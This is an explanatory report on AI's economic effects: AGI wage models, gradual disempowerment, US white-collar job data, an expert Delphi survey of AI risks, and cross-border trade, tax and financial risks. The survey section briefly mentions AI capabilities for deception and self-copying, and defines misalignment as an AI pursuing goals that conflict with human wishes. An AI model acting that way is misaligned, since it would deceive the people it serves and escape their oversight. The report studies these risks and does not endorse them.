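In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He also assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, a person's pay can be no higher than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Because total computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

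Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^28 for everyone alive combined. The world's computers can now perform about 10^21, but in the very long run they might reach 10^54. Human work would then be a negligible part of the total, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power.

Yet Restrepo also proves that, in his model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some workers set up a zone without AI and went on working as before, they would earn their old wages there. In an efficient market, their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much, because otherwise moving them into it would raise total output. Wages in a single profession could still fall, as radiographers' would if AI suddenly learned to do the last task that only they could do.

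This seems to conflict with the example in which labour income fell to 0.14, but the two models treat automated tasks differently. In Edhan and Hellman's equations, people can't go back to a task that AI has taken over, so automation crowds them into a shrinking set of tasks. In Restrepo's model, they can return to any task at any time.

Restrepo's proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production needs land or energy too, the people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for them, and the proof no longer holds. He thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both, and because people own land as well as labour. But rising rents would do little for families that own no land. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear therefore depends heavily on whether essential resources stay scarce and on who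 owns them.

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. He raises this as a question about meaning and purpose, but it also matters politically, because a general strike would be useless if nobody missed the strikers.

### Lower wages, dependence and loss of power

People debating AI and jobs often treat lower wages, dependence on payments from the state and loss of political power as a single problem. Each could happen without the others, and they differ greatly in how much they threaten humanity.

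Lower wages could cause misery in many countries, but governments could in principle make up for them. In the example where labour income fell to 0.14, output was 19 times its original level. A tax of about 1% on the income of the owners of capital and AI would restore workers' original income, if it didn't discourage investment. Any poverty in such an economy would result from a failure to share, whether from a lack of will or from competition between countries for companies that can move.

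Dependence on transfers is harder to judge. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on payments from the state, and politicians still compete for their votes. But those societies still need the work of the pensioners' children and grandchildren. If AI replaced workers, tax revenue could also fall just as more people needed help. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax income from work much more heavily than income from capital. A country can avoid the loss of revenue by changing its taxes, so dependence is not in itself a danger to humanity.

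Loss of political power is different, because people without it can't correct anything else that goes wrong. If the loss were permanent and worldwide, it would threaten humanity as a whole, and so would permanent worldwide poverty. But in a rich economy, poverty could be permanent only if those in charge refused to share and nobody could make them, which would itself be a loss of political power.

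The economic models can't show that people would lose political power. Their equations would be the same for a labour share of 0.7% in a country with free elections as in a dictatorship. To conclude that people would lose power, Kulveit and colleagues also need several political assumptions: that governments look after their people largely because they need them; that AI can replace soldiers and officials as well as office workers and drivers; that people fail to protect themselves while they still have some leverage; and that all this happens in every country, or at least in every country powerful enough to matter.

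### Objections and replies

The first economic objection is that wages can rise while the labour share falls. A worker's hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If output per hour rises from $100 to $130 while the share falls from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $60 to $65. Autor and Kausik applied this reasoning to data from the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. They estimate that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in all 12, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

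This result weakens the premise that automation makes workers poor. It is weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does nearly everything, because the American labour share fell only from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, far short of a fall to 6% or 0.7%. Autor and Kausik's formula implies that wages must eventually fall if the share keeps shrinking while capital per worker stays the same, since a share of zero means a wage of zero. They also assume competitive markets. If the share fell because a few companies had gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages would fall with it.

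The argument about disempowerment can hold even if workers don't become poor. In relative disempowerment, people are well off but still lose their influence. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that a falling labour share could threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers don't own much of the capital.

Another objection is that people's influence doesn't depend on being needed, because they would keep their votes and property even if they lost their jobs. Laws and constitutions do restrain governments, and many people care about others who are of no economic use to them. But votes and property protect people only if officials carry out election results and courts and police enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution,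 despite starting with most of the advantages. Those landowners did not become destitute, though, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

The sociological critique of gradual disempowerment is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of it treat people as onlookers and consider only the effects that make matters worse. In England, the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens now are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects serious conflict between them and groups whose income depends on AI, such as the employees of AI companies.

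Jedlička's objection to the premise that people would fail to act in time is strong, because people would almost certainly notice a change that put millions out of work. But the Luddites resisted new machines and failed to stop them. Hollywood's writers had leverage when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away that kind of leverage and to help governments suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, while employers and armies still depended on people.

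Societies might also decide to keep people in certain roles. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that we may prefer human teachers and artists, and may feel a moral duty to keep people involved in medicine and politics. If so, AI would not take over every role it could do better than people. Susskind accepts that these preferences might change as AI improves. Even if people stay in these roles, they may lose much of their power, for example if a minister always follows an AI's advice.

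Spreading the ownership of AI would make it less likely that its income goes to a small group. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, assess taxes on robots and computing power, public investment funds, and windfall clauses, under which companies would promise to share extraordinary profits. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, stresses competition policy, which could stop a few companies from capturing most of the gains. AI systems might even come to control wealth themselves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a law requiring any company run by AI to have identifiable human owners.

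These measures could prevent poverty, and Norway's fund shows that a democracy can share out a windfall. But the measures would do less to protect citizens' political power. If the state holds the shares and pays out the dividends, citizens depend on the state. Giving each citizen shares directly would reduce this dependence, but shareholders don't always control the company. In the scheme Arbel and colleagues propose, AI systems would run the company from day to day, and shareholders might not understand its decisions well enough to object.

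Perhaps AI itself could solve the problem. An AI that faithfully served a citizen could explain a new law, spot an attempt to weaken elections and bargain on her behalf. If this worked, people could keep up with an economy too fast and complex to follow alone. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists help from advanced AI as one reason to think the danger may not be pressing. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such AI delegates as one remedy.

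They reply that people could lose control even if every AI obeyed its instructions. An AI working for a company or a ministry would serve that organization, but not necessarily the public. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Other boards would then hesitate to overrule theirs. The outcome might depend on whether ordinary citizens had AI as capable as that used by companies and governments.

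Some people might not regard this outcome as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility of a happy society managed by benevolent AI. This challenges the last step of the argument, that losing influence means losing something of great value. Whether it does depends partly on how much self-government matters for its own sake. It would also matter a great deal whether people had chosen the arrangement or drifted into it, and whether they could leave.

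Finally, Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues claim, because countries have such different institutions. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States regulates AI more loosely. If even a few large countries kept their people in charge, the danger would no longer threaten all of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some countries might give up part of the gains from AI to protect their citizens' influence, but they worry that the most powerful economies would then be the ones whose people had the least say.

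## What do labour-market data and expert forecasts show so far?

The argument that AI could make people economically unnecessary starts with measurable things such as hiring and pay. Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining, reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. RAISE US's partners include several companies that sell AI, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

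### The missing white-collar jobs

In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) extended the 2005–2019 trend in US white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

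The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks, ten leave in a year and the manager replaces only six. The office then has 96 clerks, although it has dismissed nobody. The people who lose out are job seekers, who don't appear in layoff counts. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, it hardly changed.

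The size of the gap depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a shortfall of 2.3 million office jobs compared with what the hiring patterns of 2010 to 2019 would have produced. Part of the difference may come from counting different industries. The years from 2010 to 2019 were also a long recovery from a recession, so a trend that starts in 2010 rises more steeply than one that includes the recession.

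A similar gap misled people after the pandemic, when American employers had over five million fewer jobs on their payrolls than if the earlier trend had continued. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* argued that this number was inflated, because extending the trend meant assuming that falling unemployment would have kept boosting hiring as it had before 2020. The paper estimated that the shortfall in October 2022 was 810,000 jobs.

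Even a gap of the right size wouldn't show what caused it. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention higher interest rates, which make companies cautious about expanding, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also suggests that AI isn't the whole explanation. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, only about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised any work around it. Axios replies that a correction after the pandemic should not have lasted more than three years. That is a fair point, but ordinary software and simpler office procedures could also have reduced the need for staff.

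### Comparing jobs that AI can and can't do

To isolate AI's effect, researchers can compare workers whose tasks AI does well with workers whose tasks it does badly. A slump in the whole economy would hurt both groups, so a difference between them is better evidence of AI's effect than a departure from an earlier trend. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen made this comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP.

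In their July 2026 update, the researchers estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software engineering, was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *The Office Apprenticeship That Built Generations of Experts Is Disappearing*. For example, if the number of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. They found no such gap among experienced workers in the same occupations.

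This is the strongest evidence that AI has already left some people without jobs, but exposure to AI is not the only way these jobs differ from others. Many are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

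Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little sign that AI affected unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible.

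Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If AI were keeping new graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen more than the other groups'. It didn't rise significantly more, and it didn't jump compared with earlier summers. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The only positive result was some evidence of a link with occupations that allow remote work.

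Both studies could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is missing from the software payroll without being unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is stronger evidence against a large wave of joblessness than against a loss of good first jobs. A survey can also miss a small effect because it includes a limited number of recent graduates.

Other broad reviews have reached cautious conclusions. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, found no clear effect on employment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describe the labour-market effects as "small and somewhat mixed". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see some effect on people early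 in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and think most of the change is still to come.

### What employers report

American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts between January and August 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). In all of 2025, they cited it in 54,836. Employers may overstate AI's role, because they may prefer to credit new technology than to admit that sales are falling. Total planned job cuts over the same eight months were also at their lowest in four years, as Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) reports.

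In a New York Fed survey, only 4% of service companies had laid off staff because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, but about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. This fits the Burning Glass picture of missing hires. The survey also helps explain why the effects are small. Although 61% of service companies used AI, only 17% of employees did so in the typical company.

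Wages in occupations exposed to AI haven't collapsed. The job site Indeed found that advertised pay in these occupations grew 5.7% more than in other occupations since ChatGPT appeared, after allowing for changes in the mix of occupations. The difference shrank to 2.4% once Indeed also allowed for seniority, and it was much smaller for entry-level posts than for senior ones. AI may therefore be making experienced people more valuable while employers recruit fewer beginners. But advertised pay covers only jobs companies still want to fill.

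### Growth and productivity

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy should produce much more per worker. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the signs of such an increase so far "debatable and not large". His estimates concern companies' spending on AI, which affects the economy whether or not it replaces anyone.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, companies were spending 1.3% of GDP more on data centres and equipment than the earlier trend implied. He assumes that 75% of this went on imports, which don't add to American output. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending, and the full model, which also includes knock-on effects and higher interest rates, gives about the same result. Rising share prices have also made people richer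 and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP.

The boom has also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. Spending on AI may therefore be hiding some of the job losses that AI causes. Furman's model predicts that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Unemployment would rise, and people might blame automation even though the cause was disappointment with AI.

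Official productivity figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that grew by only 0.07%. That measure excludes gains from using existing staff and machines harder. It also adjusts for the amount of equipment workers have, so harder use doesn't explain the whole difference between the two figures. Both figures are far below the nineteenfold rise in output in the earlier example of an economy that had automated 90% of its tasks.

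### Evidence from outside the United States

TRR, a Swedish organisation that helps dismissed white-collar workers find new jobs, examined data on about 50,000 of them. It found no sign that the share who lost their jobs because of AI had risen in recent years, Realtid reports. New graduates in Sweden are finding it much harder to get a first job, but several economists warn against blaming AI for this. TRR's data can't show whether AI is the cause, because it covers only people who have lost a job.

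The British bank Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 roles, roughly 5% of its workforce. Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive described AI's part in the decision as "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The article's author advises a professional services firm whose British business no longer expects to hire juniors. Cases like these illustrate how AI can change hiring but don't measure how common such changes are.

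Worldwide figures mostly measure exposure to AI, not lost jobs. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found in 2025 that one worker in four was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and expected these jobs to change more often than disappear (cited in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). The World Economic Forum estimates that 37% of young workers are in occupations with medium to high exposure, with shares of 75% in Eastern Asia, 69% in Northern America and 63% in Europe (cited in Business Today, *AI is killing entry level jobs. Who will become tomorrow’s leaders?*). Poorer regions may be less exposed, but that wouldn't protect them from effects that arrive through trade.

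### A survey of 272 experts

Data about the present can't settle what AI will do next, so some researchers ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study comparing AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 people from 37 countries, including academics, company staff, officials and members of civil society groups, about 24 risks.

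The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most famous. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and could explain them. In October they saw how everyone had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could change their ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

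For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. Harm was catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

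The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for some of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
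| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, that could cause harm through misuse, accidents or the AI's own goals. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Competitive dynamics are races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

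Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, one of which was inequality and unemployment. One expert said that inequality is deeply rooted in economic and social systems, and that AI could destroy jobs in some sectors while enriching the people who own it. Saeri and colleagues add that such problems call for competition policy and protection for workers, and that better technical safeguards inside a model can't solve them.

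### How much the percentages mean

An 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment does not strongly support treating economic change as a danger to humanity, because the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe is low. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, more than eight times as much. If each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would have paid $70,000, the lost pay would come to $105 billion in a single year. An expert who attributed all the missing jobs to AI, and counted lost pay as a financial loss, could conclude that the catastrophe had already happened.

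The top level of the scale also covers very different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. One expert might have been thinking of a costly recession and another of the end of democracy, and both answers would go into the same average. The 11% therefore can't be split into a chance of hardship and a chance of permanent disempowerment.

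The study doesn't show that job losses are more dangerous than misaligned AI, even though its figure for inequality and unemployment (11%) is higher than its figure for misalignment (9%). Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the two figures come from different groups, and the groups ranged from 34 to 163 people. The uncertainty is also much larger than two percentage points. For power centralisation under business as usual, for instance, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Much of what people fear from misaligned AI also falls under dangerous capabilities, which the experts rated at 12% even with mitigations.

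The percentages can't be added together, because one chain of events, such as a reckless race that ends in a cyberattack, could count under several risks. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each therefore don't make catastrophe almost certain. The description of pragmatic mitigations was also only one sentence long, so each expert could have imagined a different set of policies.

Saeri and colleagues state that the figures are averages of people's beliefs. They chose specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Both factors may have raised the estimates. The survey's scale and time frame may have lowered the estimates for unemployment, because slow social change is harder to picture in deaths and dollars than a sudden attack, and a five-year horizon leaves out most of a process that could take decades.

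### Forecasting tournaments

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament, tried to change each other's minds about how likely various disasters were. According to Saeri and colleagues, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Tournament estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as one that kills about 800 million people, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

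The highest of these estimates is about a sixtieth of the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for dangerous capabilities. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since the tournaments set a death threshold 800 times as high and didn't count financial losses. The participants also differed, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher chances of extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. However, a good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to a technology with no precedent, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

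The tournaments have a different weakness when applied to the economic argument. People everywhere could live comfortably but permanently lose control of their governments without anyone dying. A forecaster who thought this likely could still correctly answer 0.01% to the question about 800 million deaths. The Delphi scale did cover such an outcome, but grouped it with much smaller losses.

### From lost jobs to lost power

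Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and two colleagues worked out four scenarios for the American economy without attaching probabilities to them. In one, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time, roughly 2% of the labour force, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). By comparison, competition from cheap Chinese goods cost the United States an estimated 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated many factory towns. Elmendorf expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of those affected will find new work.

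Serious disruption is therefore plausible. The evidence on young workers is disputed, but it is what one would expect at the start of such a disruption. Even with 3 million people out of work, though, the economy would still depend on the other 98% of its workers, who would keep their current leverage.

The small effects so far are weak evidence against the more extreme forecast, in which AI comes to do nearly all work. Employment would look much as it does today whether AI was about to level off or replace most office workers. Elmendorf says that AI's effect on jobs so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. One reason is that companies have barely started using AI. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that it could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but says that only about a third of companies' experiments with it succeed.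 He expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive.

Data on jobs also can't test the political half of the argument about gradual disempowerment, because they can't show whether people have permanently lost power or only temporarily lost work. People in a country with high unemployment could still vote out their government, and people in a country with full employment could have jobs in which they only approve an AI's decisions. Better evidence would include a steep fall in labour's share of income across many countries, governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies, and armies or ministries that could run without human staff.

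## Do the economic effects of AI stop at national borders?

Taxes, schools and welfare payments are national, so each government can deal with its own country's job losses if the people who gain from AI live in the same country as the people who lose. In the earlier example of a highly automated economy, a small tax on the owners of capital and AI could make up for workers' lost income, but the workers' government couldn't collect it from owners who lived abroad.

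Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how technology could make a whole country worse off by lowering the price of its main export, leaving too few winners at home to compensate the losers. No global system exists for making winners in other countries pay, and it would be hard to build one while governments care mainly about their own citizens.

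### Trade

Many poor countries have grown by exporting goods made by low-paid workers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) gives the example of a garment worker who earns $3 a day and competes with an American who earns $150. South Korea moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry and then electronics, and its output per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. If machines could sew shirts more cheaply than workers paid $3 a day, a country with little to offer except cheap labour would struggle to start growing this way.

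Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model of the world economy to show how this could make a country poorer:

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is world output, K is capital (including people's skills), L is the world's supply of basic labour, and α is capital's share of income. The poor country in the model has workers but no capital. Its workers make simple goods for export, and each earns (1−α)Y/L. A labour-saving invention raises α, because capital takes over some of the work.

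Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 workers, 25 of them in the poor country. An invention then raises α from 1/3 to 1/2.

| | Before the invention | After the invention |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 126.0 | 141.4 |
| Pay per worker | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Poor country's income | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| Income of all other countries | 105.0 | 123.7 |

The other countries gain more than five times as much as the poor country loses. Workers in those countries also earn less, but their governments can tax the gains and compensate them. The poor country's government has no such gains to tax, only its workers' reduced pay.

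The result depends on how much capital there is. With 800 units instead of 200, the same invention would raise pay from 1.33 to 1.41, because the increase in output would outweigh workers' smaller share of it. Pay can also recover over time if higher profits lead investors to build more capital, and in the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers may not end up better off if production also needs something scarce, such as land, whose owners could take the gains. The model therefore proves that an entire country can lose from labour-saving technology, but not that any particular country will.

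Rich countries' migration rules may make such inventions more common. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that these rules keep unskilled workers scarce and expensive in rich countries, which encourages companies there to automate unskilled work. Once a machine exists, companies can often use it cheaply in countries where workers are plentiful, so poorer countries bear the consequences of a policy they had no part in making.

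### Evidence from India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines both sell office work to foreign companies, so they are good places to look for economic effects of AI that cross borders. India's information technology (IT) services industry takes in $315 billion a year and employs nearly 6 million people, according to *The great IT reset* (Singh, 2026). It added 445,000 jobs in the financial year ending in 2022 but only 135,000 in the one ending in 2026. However, the 2022 figure comes from a hiring boom after the pandemic, and the industry was still growing in 2026.

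More recent counts seem to conflict. Amar Ujala's *एआई बना संकट* (2026) cites the staffing firm Xpheno's finding that six large Indian IT companies had 24,422 fewer employees in October 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of about 3%. But Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the top five companies added employees between April and September. Both can be right if the companies lost roughly 40,000 people during the preceding winter. Otherwise the two counts must cover different employees.

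Prices are better evidence of a loss through trade than the number of jobs. Clients are demanding steep price cuts from Indian IT companies and increasingly want to pay for results, not hours worked, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026). Suppose an American bank used to pay an Indian company $10 million a year to test its software and now pays $8 million. The bank keeps the other $2 million, and India can't tax it. India as a whole would still gain if the lower price brought in enough new orders.

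Outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people in the Philippines and makes up about 10% of the economy, according to the BBC's *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*. In the article, a former writer in the industry says that she and her colleagues trained the AI that replaced them. But employment has kept rising. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* reports that call centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025. He warns that companies might have hired even more people without AI, which the totals can't show.

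In the slower of the industry's own two scenarios for 2028, revenue rises from about $40 billion to $43.3 billion while employment falls from 1.89 million to 1.85 million, according to the Daily Tribune's *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (2026). In the faster one, employment reaches 2.14 million. The slower scenario would hurt those who lost their jobs, but the country would earn more from abroad and could in principle use some of the money to support them. Much of the profit may go to foreign owners, though, because multinationals run many of the largest operations.

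Researchers who studied 25 countries with a combined 3.5 billion people expect AI's effects to be slower and milder in many developing countries, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. Workers in low-income countries were less exposed to AI than workers in rich ones, because more of them do manual or face-to-face work and many lack reliable electricity or internet.

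A study of existing jobs can't measure the loss of industries that a country hoped to build. According to AI Frontiers, Kenya wants to attract a million outsourcing jobs over five years. If AI takes over that work first, Kenya will lose a route out of poverty even if no Kenyan is dismissed. But AI could also give developing countries medical and engineering advice that they now have to import, according to a blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank. A country that buys more expertise than it sells might gain overall.

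Economic upheaval from AI is a cross-border risk for countries that depend on exporting labour, because decisions by companies abroad can lower their national income. It isn't a risk to all of humanity, because the same technology that impoverished these countries would make others richer, and the richer countries could help if they chose to.

### Tax

When AI replaces workers, their country loses tax revenue, which is harder to recover if the AI is foreign. If a company in Nairobi replaces its accountants with an American AI service, Kenya loses the income tax the accountants paid, while the AI company may record its profit in the United States or a third country with low taxes. Multinational technology companies already move profits by transferring ownership of assets such as software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

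Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford propose a token tax as a remedy in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026). AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. The tax would add a percentage to that charge and go to the government of the customer's country. With a 10% tax, an AI company that billed a Kenyan customer $1 would owe Kenya 10 cents, even if the model ran in Texas. The company could not reduce the tax by moving its data centre or headquarters.

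An invented example illustrates how much this might raise. A country imports all its AI services. Its companies replace staff who earned $1,000 million a year with foreign AI that costs $300 million a year, and keep the $700 million difference as profit. The country taxes wages at 25% and profits at 20%.

Irwin, Wu and Barez would exempt sales between businesses because they don't want to discourage investment in AI. A 10% token tax would therefore raise nothing from the $300 million that companies spend on AI to replace staff. If households spent another $100 million on AI services, the tax would raise $10 million.

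| Source of revenue ($ million) | Before AI | After AI, if companies declare the profit at home | After AI, if they move the profit abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on the extra profit | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Token tax | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 10 |

These figures leave out the tax the former staff would pay if they found other work and any benefits they would need if they didn't. The token tax closes only a small part of the gap. To raise the missing $110 million from households alone, the rate would have to be 110%. A rate of 27.5% would be enough if the tax also covered businesses and nobody cut back on AI because of the higher price.

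It matters much more whether the country can tax the profits of companies that save money by using AI. It can tax local businesses, such as a chain of bakeries, on its own, but a multinational may be able to record the saving in another country.

A token tax would also be hard to enforce. Companies could avoid it by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are publicly available, and running it on their own computers, which would leave no sale to tax. Only the AI company knows for certain how many tokens a model has used, including reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin, Wu and Barez want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers, but acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably without access to the model's inner workings. For a small country, the cloud company would often be foreign as well.

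Powerful countries might retaliate. When European governments taxed the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a group of countries, such as the EU, could adopt the tax together, since a group is harder to punish than one country. This would require joint action, but not the agreement of every major power.

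Korinek and Stiglitz discuss two broader reforms. A minimum tax rate for multinationals would stop countries from undercutting one another to attract them. Governments could also divide a company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula. For example, if the formula used only sales, and a company with $10 billion in profit made 2% of its sales in Kenya, Kenya could tax $200 million of that profit. Companies would find it hard to manipulate such a formula, but it might favour rich countries, where people buy more.

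Tax competition is a cross-border risk because a country that attracts profits with low rates takes revenue from others. It is also one of the better cases for an international agreement on the economic effects of AI, because the harm comes directly from differences between countries' rules, and a country that raises its own rate may only drive profits elsewhere.

### Finance

AI could damage economies through financial markets before it replaces many workers. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

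The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the biggest data centres, to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. That would be about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion and that they have sold bonds in nine currencies. Their lenders are therefore spread across many countries.

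Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the developer then fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Financing is opaque when a company borrows through separate entities, which makes it hard for a lender to know how much the company owes in total.

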